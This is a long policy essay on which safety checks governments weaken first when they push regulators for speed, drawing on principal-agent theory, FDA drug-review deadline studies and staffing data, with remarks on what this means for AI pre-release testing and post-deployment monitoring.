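# Which AI safety checks are cut first when regulators are pushed to move faster

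## Checks before and after approval, and the ways they are weakened

In most countries, a company needs approval from a public authority before it can sell a new drug, start up a reactor or build a motorway. The authority requires tests and studies before approval and, at least in principle, keeps monitoring the drug, reactor or road for as long as it is in use. Governments sometimes decide that this process takes too long or costs too much, and they change rules, deadlines, budgets or staffing to make approval faster or cheaper. These changes, usually called streamlining, reduce some safety checks and leave others largely intact. Monitoring after approval may be the first to be cut, since no company is waiting for it, but in some cases governments have cut checks before approval instead, for example by exempting whole classes of building projects from environmental review.

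The answer matters to people drafting AI rules, as many were in late 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models. In November, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) announced House members' plans for an AI safety law in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British Prime Minister's Office (2026) called for an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they manage risks.

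A legislature may have to choose between a demanding test before release and a light test followed by close monitoring. The second option is attractive only while the monitoring lasts. If governments in a hurry cut monitoring first, the country is left with little more than the light test. A law that relies entirely on tests before release has a similar weakness if those tests are the first to be cut.

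### One product, from application to years of use

A pre-approval check is a test, review or assessment that somebody must finish before a product or project may go ahead. For example, before a company may sell a belt-worn pump that gives patients painkillers at home, the regulator might require laboratory tests of the motor, a trial in 400 patients and a factory inspection.

After the regulator approves the pump and hospitals start giving it to patients, post-approval monitoring begins. This means inspection, surveillance or follow-up study of something already in use. Inspectors return to the factory every two years, the regulator's staff search complaints for patterns, and the company follows 2,000 patients. The follow-up is needed because the trial was small. A fault that affects one patient in a thousand has only about a one-in-three chance of appearing at least once among 400 people,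 but about an 86 percent chance among 2,000.

Real regulators divide their work in much the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024), a briefing on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), separates the review of applications before a product is marketed from the surveillance, studies and reporting that follow. This monitoring is meant to be routine. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, the FDA reviews incoming data on approved drugs every six to twelve months.

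A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a regulator or the public about tests, risks or incidents. For example, if a pump delivers ten times the right dose, the company might have fifteen days to report it. Reporting duties also apply before approval, when the company must hand over laboratory tests that went badly. They cost a government much less than inspection, but depend much more on the company's honesty.

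Enforcement means acting on what the regulator has learned, by ordering a repair, fining the company or taking the pump off the market. It is not a check, but the checks are worth little without it. Hearing of twenty overdoses does little to protect patients if the regulator never orders a recall.

For AI, the dividing line is the release of a model or system. Developers or outside testers look for dangerous abilities before release, and monitoring comes after. *AI Model Registries* (2024), which proposes a government register of AI models, defines this monitoring as tracking a deployed system's performance, security and reliability. The two kinds of check examine different things, so one is a poor substitute for the other. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI systems while they run, draws on drug safety to argue for monitoring the system "as actually used", which may have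 changed greatly since it passed the test. The same problem arises when pump patients learn to override the dose limit.

### Five ways to weaken a check

In *Measuring environmental policy change*, Knill, Schulze and Tosun (2011) distinguish between ending a policy altogether, dropping one of its instruments, and loosening an instrument or applying it to fewer people. They warn that a researcher who looks at only one of these can misjudge how much has changed. Most weakening of safety checks happens in one of five ways.

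The simplest way to weaken a check is to abolish it. For example, a legislature drops the requirement for a follow-up study, and the company stops phoning patients. Another example is the revocation of the 2023 US executive order on AI, which *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) lists as an instance of policy volatility.

A government can also keep the check but apply it to fewer cases. For example, it might require a factory visit only for pumps that deliver the strongest drugs and approve the rest on paperwork. Lowering the standard within each case, such as requiring a trial of 100 patients instead of 400, has a similar effect. The two can be grouped together, though Knill and his co-authors record coverage and strictness separately.

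Postponing a check keeps the requirement in the statute with a later date, which looks milder, but every pump sold before that date goes unchecked, and the date can be moved again. If the regulator lets the company finish its patient trial after approval, it postpones a pre-approval check but also adds post-approval monitoring, so anyone counting only monitoring would record an improvement.

The fourth way to weaken a check is to make it voluntary. *Regulation and its metrics* (Radaelli and Rangoni, 2025) describes the opposite change. In 2004, rating agencies, the firms that grade borrowers' reliability, had only a non-binding international code. By 2009, a European Union regulation required them to hold a licence and exposed them to sanctions. Reversing that change could leave the text of the standard almost the same while removing the consequence for ignoring it. Careful companies would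 probably keep complying, but the regulator was worried about the others.

The fifth way leaves the law unchanged but takes away the staff, time or money needed to carry it out. For example, the rules still call for a visit to the pump factory every two years, but half the inspectors have gone. *Structural Deregulation*, a 2021 law review article by Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs, is the fullest account of this in the United States. It covers practices such as leaving posts empty, moving resources elsewhere, sidelining experts and loading an agency with busywork. Radaelli and Rangoni describe a measure of regulation that takes this into account, called "formal intensity", which is roughly the capacity to implement and supervise a rule, as distinct from how strict the rule is on paper.

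### Why missing staff are the hardest loss to see

To repeal a rule, a US agency normally has to publish its plan, take comments and defend the result in court. Choices about management and personnel are exempt from that procedure. *Structural Deregulation* describes the result as "death by a thousand cuts", in which each cut is too small to attract a lawsuit and the total effect becomes apparent only years later.

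Checks sometimes weaken without anyone deciding to weaken them. Suppose the pump regulator has ten inspectors who each visit twenty factories a year. With 400 factories, each one gets a visit every two years. If the industry grows to 800 factories and the regulator still has ten inspectors, each one gets a visit every four years. Gravey and Jordan, in *Policy dismantling at EU level*, use the term "dismantling by default" for protection that shrinks because politicians do not adjust it to new conditions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on how to track AI's role in AI research, distinguishes between the oversight a process needs, the capacity for oversight, and the oversight that people actually achieve. The important gap is between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved, and it can widen even if the budget stays the same.

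The worst difficulty is that cutting monitoring also removes the evidence that would show the effects of the cut. Dutch care homes illustrate the reverse case, in which reporting improved. From 2009 the national health inspectorate pressed homes for the elderly to handle medicines more safely. *Understanding the impact of supervision on reducing medication risks* (Vermeulen, Kleefstra and colleagues, 2017) examined ten of these homes. Inspectors found risks in 52 of the 115 items they assessed in 2010, and in 20 a year later. Yet the share of patients with a reported medication incident had jumped between 2009 and 2010. Interviews with people responsible for medication safety in the homes largely explained the increase. Employees had become less afraid to report mistakes, so more mistakes appeared in the statistics.

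The sample is tiny, and most of the researchers worked for the inspectorate, which had an interest in finding that inspection helps. One medical director told them that most of the improvement came from the home itself. But the effect on the numbers agrees with other medical research. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling studies of side effects, warns that studies which look carefully for harm report more of it. *Towards standardized measurement of adverse events in spine surgery* likewise says that "No report does not equal no occurrence." So a government that dismisses its inspectors may well see reported incidents fall, and may take that as proof that it never needed them.

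To find out whether a government has weakened a check, one has to examine the check itself, because figures for actual harm are also an unreliable guide. Knill and colleagues compared clean-air rules with emissions in 24 rich democracies between 1976 and 2003 and could not consistently link the two, since emissions also change with the economy, fuel choices and many other factors.

The other four ways are still not transparent. Pollex and Lenschow (2019), in *Many faces of dismantling*, argue that policy-makers in the European Union can change what an environmental law does after its adoption, through technical acts that never go back to the legislature. Staff shortages are visible where an agency publishes its headcount or inspection hours, but someone who reads only the statute would not know to look for those figures.

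### Three meanings of "cut first"

Suppose the pump regulator goes through three years of streamlining, and suppose that it keeps honest records of staff hours.

| Check | Hours a year before | Hours a year after | When the cut took effect | Hours lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling incident reports | 2,000 | 1,800 | Year 1 | 200 | 10% |
| Pre-approval review | 60,000 | 48,000 | Year 2 | 12,000 | 20% |
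| Factory inspections | 10,000 | 4,000 | Year 3 | 6,000 | 60% |

Which check the government cut first depends on the measure. It cut the handling of incident reports earliest. Pre-approval review lost the most hours, twice as many as factory inspections, but inspections lost by far the largest share of their original hours.

Researchers who study the welfare state have the same problem. *Country-level comparisons of welfare state change measures* reports that different measures of change give inconsistent, and in several cases contrary, findings for the same country. It seems better to give all the available figures and say when they disagree. If one has to choose, the share lost is usually closest to what a patient would want to know, which is how much of the old protection is left. It is still a rough measure, because hours don't measure safety directly and the first tenth of an inspection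 budget may go on visits that never find anything. For a postponement, there may be no hours to count, only the months of delay and the number of products that went through in the meantime.

The date that counts is the one on which a change took effect, because governments announce more changes than they make. In 1992 the British government listed 37 European laws that it wanted repealed or weakened, and other governments followed with lists and reviews of their own. Gravey and Jordan studied the next quarter-century of such efforts in environmental policy and found no significant dismantling. Some of the early attempts were largely symbolic, and later ones failed to gather enough support.

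### The starting point

Comparisons between old industries and new ones can mislead, because a government cannot cut a check that never existed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review which found that only 9 percent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. If streamlining left those plans alone, monitoring would appear to have survived, even though 91 percent of the tools had no plan. For AI in general, *AI Model Registries* found in 2024 that no country had robust national standards for monitoring after deployment. When so little monitoring exists to begin with, a small loss is weak evidence of how well governments protect it.

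Even for an existing check, the measured loss can depend on the starting year. If 10,000 hours was the normal level for the factory inspections in the table, they lost 60 percent. But if the regulator had doubled inspections from 5,000 hours for a single year after a run of overdoses, the loss from the old normal is 20 percent, the same as for pre-approval review, and the table no longer has its most striking number. The fairest baseline is probably an ordinary year shortly before the streamlining began. Delaying a check that a legislature has enacted but not yet brought into force removes a promised protection rather than a working one, so it should be listed separately from cuts such as the dismissal of an inspector.

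Outsiders sometimes have no baseline for measuring cuts to a check because the check itself is secret. In 2026 the US government had an unpublished framework for reviewing advanced AI models before wide deployment. Civil society groups wrote to ask for its terms, and one of them, Protect Democracy, went to court, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*, published by IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. While the terms stay secret, officials could halve the review without outsiders being able to show it.

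Comparing a reactor inspection with an AI incident report therefore requires the same record for each: which check the government weakened, in which of the five ways, when the change took effect, and whether anyone later restored it. The record also gives the amount lost and its share of the original wherever a usable baseline exists. For the invented regulator, one entry would say that factory inspections, a form of post-approval monitoring, were left in law without enough staff in year 3, fell from 10,000 hours to 4,000, and were not restored. Whether a check was restored needs to be checked as carefully as the other items, because a legislature can bring back an abolished rule with one vote, but an agency that has lost its experienced inspectors may have the money for new ones long before it has people who know how a pump fails.

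## Why a regulator judged on speed neglects monitoring

A government that wants faster approvals usually starts by measuring how long they take. It might give the pump regulator ten months for each application and ask the director to explain every decision that took a year. It is unlikely to ask about a factory inspection that found nothing wrong, because nobody can measure the harm that the visit prevented. Economists who have studied this problem conclude that people do less of the work that isn't measured. If that holds for regulators, monitoring should be cut first. But companies waiting for a decision have their own reasons to attack the checks before approval, and they can pay lobbyists to do it.

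### Several tasks, only some of them measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants an employee to do several things but can measure only some of them. One example was a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. One teacher in South Carolina had given pupils the answers to test questions to improve her own rating.

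In the model, the employee divides their time among the tasks, and how tiring the work is depends only on the total hours. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance, so the employee puts every extra hour where it earns the most. A task that the employer can't measure earns no bonus, so if the measured task earns any bonus, the employee spends all their time on it.

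Unmeasured work gets done only because people will do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that, up to a point, employees don't mind working and will divide their time between tasks as their employer asks. A bonus for one task gives them a reason to favor it over the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the employer may therefore do best to pay a flat wage, even if it can measure one of the tasks perfectly.

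They use this result to explain a puzzle about builders. Contracts for home remodelling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and miserable. Commercial construction contracts often do. The explanation they offer is that a commercial buyer can specify and check the quality of the work, while a homeowner who paid for punctuality would get a punctual builder and a bad kitchen. (They concede that homeowners also change their designs often, which would make such clauses hard to enforce.)

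The result depends on the tasks competing for time. In a more general version of the model, the best bonus for the measured task rises with B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task makes further effort on the other harder, and C₂₂ is how quickly further effort on the unmeasured task gets harder as effort on it increases. C₁₂ is positive if the tasks compete, which lowers the best bonus, and negative if they help each other, which raises it. A regulator's tasks could help each other if the people who track faults in last year's pumps can read this year's applications faster as a result.

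### A regulator with 100 staff

An example simpler than the 1991 model gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. An agency director divides 100 staff between approvals (*a*) and monitoring (*m*). The director wants to maximize w√a + v√m, where w is the credit the agency gets for approvals and v is the credit it gets for monitoring. The square roots represent diminishing returns, since the first ten inspectors go to the most worrying factories and the last ten to the least worrying.

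The director earns the most credit when the last person assigned to approvals adds as much as the last person assigned to monitoring, so w/(2√a) = v/(2√m). Here a and m are the numbers of approval and monitoring staff, and w and v are the weights on speed and monitoring. The ratio of approval staff to monitoring staff is therefore a/m = (w/v)². With equal weights, the director splits the staff evenly. If ministers double the reward for speed, the ratio quadruples.

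| Situation | Approval staff | Monitoring staff | √a | √m | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| Reward for speed doubled | 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 4.47 | 13.42 |
| Doubled, with a legal minimum of 40 monitoring staff | 60 | 40 | 7.75 | 6.32 | 14.07 |

Monitoring loses 60 percent of its staff even though nobody has reduced the credit for it or criticized it. If the public still values the two kinds of work equally, the sum in the last column measures the public's benefit, and doubling the reward has lowered it.

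A legal minimum of 40 monitoring staff recovers about 90 percent of that loss. It also protects monitoring from further pressure, at least on paper, because the director can't go below 40 however large w becomes. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue more generally that rules can substitute for rewards where performance is hard to measure, and they see much bureaucratic rigidity as a sensible response to that difficulty.

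The minimum has weaknesses, though. It only counts staff, and forty people with "monitoring" in their job titles may spend the week before a deadline helping with applications. If a budget cut reduces the agency to 70 staff, the minimum leaves only 30 for approvals, and applicants will soon ask the legislature to lower it. If the drive for speed instead brings in enough money to employ 250 people, a four-to-one split between approvals and monitoring gives monitoring its original 50 back. But that is a fifth of the staff instead of half, and whether patients are worse off depends on how many more pumps are in use.

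Another remedy in the 1991 paper is to split the tasks between two jobs held by different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the job with easily measured tasks should carry strong rewards and the other job weaker ones. For a regulator, this would mean a monitoring office whose staff and budget the approvals office can't borrow. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks. The evidence they cite also doesn't show that public agencies behave this way, because it comes from private businesses, such as electronics firms that tended to employ their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to measure.

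### Failures that show early and failures that show late

In research on drug approval, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, point out that anyone can see when a regulator misses a deadline, and that the punishment, a cut in resources, is certain and quick. A poor decision may also damage the agency, but that damage is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to arrive.

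In an invented example, the pump regulator will lose ten posts if it misses this year's deadlines. Moving five inspectors to approvals avoids that loss but adds a 2 percent chance of a scandal in six years, after which the agency would lose 100 posts. The expected loss from the scandal is two posts, and the director will probably have left by then. Even a conscientious director will find it hard to refuse that trade. The agency's calculation counts injuries to patients only if they lead to a scandal.

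The argument also applies to the approval decision itself. Carpenter and his co-authors studied the quality of those decisions and found more safety problems later among drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline. Whether reviewers finish on time is a poor guide to how carefully they read, so the regulator may keep every pre-approval check but do each one less thoroughly. Strictly, the multitask model implies that *unmeasured* work suffers, and monitoring is only one kind of unmeasured work. Carpenter and his co-authors also allow that the gain from quicker decisions could outweigh the harm.

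Legislators like deadlines because they seldom know enough to make the decisions themselves. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, studied the deadlines that US law sets for federal agencies. They argue that when resources are limited, a deadline shifts them away from work that has no deadline. They found that deadlines made agencies faster, but only modestly. Agencies working to a deadline were also more likely to issue "interim final" rules, which take effect before the public has commented. This evidence concerns writing rules, not approving products, but the agencies seem to have saved time by putting off public comment, which had no deadline. Gersen and O'Connell also see a benefit in deadlines, which can force a reluctant agency to act. A deadline could even favour monitoring. If the law required the agency to visit every pump factory within two years and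 punished it for missing one, the agency would move staff to inspections.

Many deadlines have no such force. According to Sylvester (2024), US agencies missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014, over half of those Congress had set. Part of the reason may be that agencies face so many. Mastrodimos (2023) cites a court's count of at least 44 deadlines for the Environmental Protection Agency in one 1984 waste law. In the example, an unenforced deadline barely changes w, so monitoring should be fairly safe from it. Wu (2025) notes that scholars have focused on penalties for lateness and proposes rewards for punctuality instead. Rewards might well make agencies faster, but they raise w just as penalties do, so unmeasured work would need the same protection.

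### Patrols and alarms

A legislature could correct this by examining the regulator's monitoring, but two political scientists, McCubbins and Schwartz, argued in 1984 that it usually has little reason to. Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process* summarises their argument, which distinguishes two ways Congress can oversee an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to sue, and waits for them to complain. Members of Congress want credit and re-election, and fire alarms let them concentrate on problems that voters already care about while somebody else pays for the oversight.

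McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that agencies are more accountable than they look. This seems too optimistic for safety monitoring. When a decision on an application is two months late, the company knows it, knows whom to blame and has a lawyer. A patient with a faulty pump doesn't know that a missed inspection would have caught the fault. The complaints that reach Congress will therefore be mostly about delay, at least until there is a disaster. Congress also does a good deal of routine oversight without being prompted by complaints, so the theory is incomplete even for Congress.

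A regulator can save effort in the same way when it oversees companies. Factory inspection is a patrol, and a reporting duty is closer to an alarm. A director short of staff can stop visiting factories and wait for incident reports. This works fairly well when a pump bursts into flames, but badly when a pump slowly damages the kidneys of people who were already ill, because neither the patient nor the doctor will think to report the pump.

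*Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, argues that external monitoring can leave officials excessively worried about being investigated. An official who fears a scandal more than a late decision might protect monitoring or refuse to approve anything doubtful.

### The case that pre-approval checks go first

The decision described so far is the director's. But streamlining often starts in a legislature or a ministry, where applicants have a say, and waiting is what hurts them.

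A company that expects to earn $2 million a month from its pump loses that much for every month of review, before it has any revenue from the product or any certainty of approval. Cutting six months from the review is worth $12 million. A follow-up study of 2,000 patients might cost $1 million a year for five years, all of it after sales have begun. The company would therefore gain $7 million by accepting the study in exchange for the six months. A rational lobbyist asks for fewer tests before approval and offers more monitoring after it.

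The company will also have sympathetic allies in patients who are in pain. They want the pump now and can tell a committee so, whereas the people a longer trial would have saved from injury don't know who they are. Carpenter and colleagues describe the 1992 US law that introduced user fees for drug reviews as a bargain, in which the FDA got more staff while drug companies and disease advocates expected quicker approvals. They add that critics of the FDA from the 1970s to the 1990s complained more about its slowness than its refusals. Outside medicine, businesses in the United States and Canada have also pressed for time goals at border crossings.

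The bargain suits politicians too. They can announce a shorter review as an achievement and answer questions about safety by promising close monitoring. On this account, monitoring might even grow during streamlining, because faster approval is conditional on it.

Companies don't always accept monitoring. Farber and O'Connell (2014) describe US food-safety rules that passed White House review only after officials removed some testing and monitoring requirements, following meetings with industry and public-interest groups. The meetings don't prove that industry was responsible. Still, most foods need no approval before sale, so food companies had no approval delay to shorten by accepting monitoring, and monitoring was the burden they faced. Established companies may also have the opposite interest from newcomers. They have already passed the pre-approval checks, which now keep competitors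 out, but they pay for inspections every year.

The larger problem is that nothing in the bargain makes the company keep its side. It will promise a great deal while it needs the regulator's consent, but after approval the promised study is just an expense. If the regulator is also short of monitoring staff, nobody with influence has much reason to insist that the study be done.

### When checking beforehand is worth the delay

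Politicians' willingness to make the bargain doesn't show whether it is good for the public. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compared rules that prevent harm with lawsuits that make companies pay for it afterwards. He identified four factors in choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the damage, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

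The company probably understands the pump's motor better than the regulator does, which favours liability. Lawsuits also cost little when accidents are rare, whereas a regulator has to pay for writing and enforcing rules whether or not anything goes wrong. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* makes this point about events of very low probability. The other two considerations favour regulation. Suppose a fault would do $200 million of damage, the company has $20 million, and victims have an even chance of tracing their injuries to the pump. The company's expected payment is $10 million, so it has a financial reason to spend only up to that amount on preventing a $200 million loss.

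Shavell concluded that society is broadly right to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly and to leave more ordinary accidents mainly to the courts. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, he treated both methods as imperfect. Regulators lack knowledge and companies can escape paying damages, which is a reason to use the two methods together.

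Shavell's comparison helps in assessing the value of monitoring, although monitoring is neither of his alternatives. Like liability, it starts after approval, but it can stop sales of a pump before most of the harm has occurred. Victims can also use it to find out which company to sue. Replacing a pre-approval check with monitoring is therefore reasonable if faults appear early, the regulator can recall the product, and the damage done before the recall is bearable. Even perfect monitoring is too late if the first failure is catastrophic or irreversible.

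### How to tell the two accounts apart

The argument from neglected work is about choices people make inside an agency, while the lobbying argument is about changes to the agency's instructions. They predict different changes, which a researcher would find in different places.

| What to look at | If agencies neglect unmeasured work | If applicants lobby against delay |
|---|---|---|
| Where the first loss appears | Monitoring staff, hours and vacancies, with the law unchanged | Laws and rules on pre-approval checks |
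| Monitoring duties in the reform itself | Absent, or present without staff | New or stricter, as part of the bargain |
| What makes the loss larger | Enforced deadlines for approvals | Expensive delays for well-organised applicants |
| A legal minimum or deadline for monitoring | Monitoring holds up much better with one than without | Little difference, since monitoring was not the target |
| An industry with many established firms and few applicants | Little pressure on monitoring | Firms turn against inspections |

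The last row matters because monitoring could be cut first for a reason other than neglect. If operators campaign against inspections and a government then cuts them, that supports the lobbying account, even though the multitask model predicts the same order of cuts.

Both accounts can also be true of the same reform at different times. For example, a legislature might shorten the review and add a monitoring duty to win votes, and over the next five years the agency might move its inspectors from monitoring to reviews, which have a deadline. The statute would then be evidence for the lobbying account, and the staffing records would be evidence for the other. Neither account would fit if a government disliked the regulator and cut every check by the same share.

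## Drug reviews: deadlines, fees and the staff left for safety monitoring

US drug approval offers a test of both accounts, because Congress has tied part of the FDA's budget to fast reviews since 1992, and auditors later counted the agency's staff. Reviews became much faster. Between 1992 and 2000, the FDA's new-drug review staff grew by 84 percent, while the rest of its staff shrank by 15 percent. Whether faster reviews let more dangerous drugs through is less clear, and Harvard researchers and FDA officials argued about it for years.

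### Fees, clocks and the 90 percent target

For at least two decades before 1992, the FDA had no deadline for reviewing a new drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 introduced deadlines and fees together. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by the audit office of Congress, describes three fees. A company usually pays one when it applies for approval. It also pays annual fees for each factory that makes its drugs and for each drug on the market that has no generic version. Congress allowed the FDA to spend this money only on reviewing applications.

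The FDA has six months from the date an application arrives to review a priority drug, meaning one that promises a significant gain over existing treatments. The limit for a standard drug was originally twelve months and fell to ten after Congress renewed the law in 1997. The target was to finish 90 percent of reviews on time. A late review can no longer count towards that target, so managers have less reason to hurry it than one still on schedule.

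These targets appear in letters from the health secretary to Congress, and no law requires the FDA to meet them, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* pointed out. But the fee law expires every five years, and by 2001 fees covered nearly half the cost of drug reviews. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the FDA took the targets seriously because it could lose tens of millions of dollars that paid its staff.

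### What patients gained from speed

According to GAO, the median time to approve a standard drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, and the median for priority drugs fell from about 21 months to 6. The fees had also paid for about a thousand more review staff, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the gain came from the deadlines rather than the extra staff.

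In a 2008 cost-benefit analysis of the FDA, the economist Tomas Philipson and three co-authors estimated that the user-fee laws, by speeding up reviews, were worth $7 billion to $20 billion to patients and another $7 billion to $11 billion to drug companies. They converted the combined gain into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that at most 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. On those figures, the faster reviews did more good than harm. However, the health gain is converted from dollars, not measured from patients' medical records, and the estimate of harm leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings.

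Some patient advocates came to regret faster access to drugs, of which the deadlines were only a part. Carpenter and his co-authors quote an AIDS activist who had campaigned for faster access and later said "We have arrived in hell", because toxic drugs were reaching patients without rigorous evidence that they worked.

The FDA could also meet its target without approving anything. The deadline applies to the agency's formal reply, which may say that it will approve the drug once the company has dealt with certain problems. The company's answer then starts another round of review. The FDA approved 54 percent of standard applications in the first round in 1998, but only 37 percent in 2001. For standard drugs with an active ingredient new to the US market, the median approval time rose from about 13 months in 1998 to about 20 in 2001. Both the FDA and the industry acknowledged to GAO that applications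 were going through more rounds so that the agency could meet its goals.

### Approvals just before the deadline

Carpenter and colleagues examined the timing of 1,034 FDA drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still under review, adjusting for the number of review staff and for differences between the largest companies.

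Under the 1992 law, priority drugs were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Before the law, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth.

Standard drugs provide the best evidence that the deadline caused the bunching. Approvals peaked in the twelfth month while the limit was twelve months, and the chance of approval in the tenth month rose sharply after the limit changed to ten. It is hard to think of anything about the drugs themselves that would have shifted at the same time. (The drop after the ten-month deadline was less clear. Approval was about twice as likely just before it as just after, but the difference was not statistically significant.)

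Carpenter and his co-authors then looked at what happened later to 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time. They adjusted for the disease, the number of existing drugs for it, the year of application, priority status and the company's experience with approvals.

| What happened after approval | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before a deadline | Statistically significant |
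|---|---|---|
| New severe ("black box") warning on the label | 3.27 | Yes |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | Yes |
| Company discontinued a form of the drug, such as one strength of tablet | 1.54 | No |

An odds ratio compares odds, which differ from probabilities. If 5 drugs in 100 normally get a severe warning, the odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 3.27 gives odds of about 0.172. Dividing the new odds by one plus the odds (0.172/1.172) gives a probability of about 0.147, or roughly 15 drugs in 100, so the risk has nearly tripled. The two measures differ much more for common events. If the normal risk were 30 in 100, the same odds ratio would raise it to 58 in 100, which is nearly double. Carpenter and his co-authors write as if 3.27 were a ratio of probabilities, which slightly overstates their result.

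Withdrawals are rare, so even a large odds ratio can mean that only a small share of drugs are withdrawn. If 1 drug in 100 normally leaves the market for safety reasons, an odds ratio of 6.92 means between 6 and 7 in 100. At the rate GAO found for the 1990s, about 3.5 percent, a sample of 337 drugs would contain only about a dozen withdrawals, so a few cases could change the result considerably.

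A plausible explanation for the pattern is that deadlines rush the end of a review, when reviewers usually settle the label's wording and consult outside experts about difficult drugs. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of a rush to finalise labels. Carpenter and his co-authors also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee of outside experts. The evidence for this was weaker for drugs approved right before a deadline, and was statistically significant in only one of their two models.

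### The FDA's rebuttal

The dispute began with an earlier, simpler study, *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008), which found severe safety problems in 14 percent of drugs approved near a deadline and 3 percent of other drugs. The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA deputy director, added that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, there would be few other drugs to compare them with.

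Carpenter answered with a 151-page memo and released his data. KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* that he admitted leaving out "four or five" severe warnings and said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" itself. In the corrected data, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13) had a severe warning or were withdrawn, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others (about 11). The correction reduced the difference from nearly fivefold to threefold, so a handful of warnings can change the result considerably. The two sides were probably counting differently, since 88 of 314 drugs is far from a vast majority.

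Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli similarly criticize the larger study with the odds ratios. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they argue that the study omits obvious alternative explanations and contains several clear errors in the data. After correcting for both, they find no robust or statistically significant link between time pressure and later safety problems. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's published criticism of the 2008 study, so they, like Carpenter, had a side in the dispute.

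Better data might not have settled the matter, because nobody assigned drugs to approval dates at random. Suppose reviewers approve straightforward drugs in the seventh month and spend the time up to the deadline arguing about drugs with a worrying trial result. Drugs approved near the deadline would then receive more warnings later, even if the deadline had done no harm.

Carpenter and colleagues tried to deal with this by matching drugs approved just before a deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. Matching works only for characteristics that somebody has recorded, as they acknowledge. Still, the objection isn't as strong as it first looks. The comparison group includes drugs approved after the deadline, and if difficult drugs simply take longer, those should have been the worst of all. (Unless the companies used the extra months to fix the problems.)

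The bunching of approvals is therefore well established, while the link with safety problems is plausible but uncertain. The exact odds ratios are not very reliable. If the link is real, the deadlines weakened a pre-approval check even though its formal requirements remained fully in force.

### Where the staff went

GAO counted the FDA's staff, in full-time posts, shortly before the user-fee law took effect and again eight years later.

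| Work | 1992 | 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing new drugs and biological products | 1,277 | 2,346 | +1,069 (+84%) |
| Everything else at the FDA | 7,736 | 6,571 | −1,165 (−15%) |
| Total | 9,013 | 8,917 | −96 (−1%) |

The shift of a thousand FDA posts from other work to reviews was indirect. Fees paid for the new reviewers, and the other posts disappeared mainly because of a condition in the user-fee law and a shortage of money for pay rises.

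The FDA could collect fees only if it kept spending at least as much of its ordinary budget on drug reviews as it had in 1992, adjusted for inflation. If it spent too little, it would lose the fees and have to dismiss reviewers. Officials couldn't tell exactly how much they had spent until the accounts closed at the end of the year, so they aimed high. From 1993 to 2001 they exceeded the minimum every year, usually by 3 to 10 percent but by 23 percent in 1996, for a total excess of about $107 million. The 1997 renewal based the new minimum on what the FDA had spent that year, which was 18 percent more than the old law required, so the extra spending became mandatory.

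Congress also failed to provide about $250 million for compulsory pay rises between 1994 and 2001. The FDA couldn't safely take that money from the reviews covered by user fees, so it cut other work, including reviews of generic and over-the-counter medicines and inspections of factories that make medical products. Inspections of medical device manufacturers declined, and the agency didn't routinely inspect makers of lower-risk devices. The missing money for pay was more than twice the overspending on reviews, so the user-fee law didn't cause every lost post. But it largely determined which posts the FDA could cut, because Congress had set a legal minimum for spending on reviews and none for monitoring.

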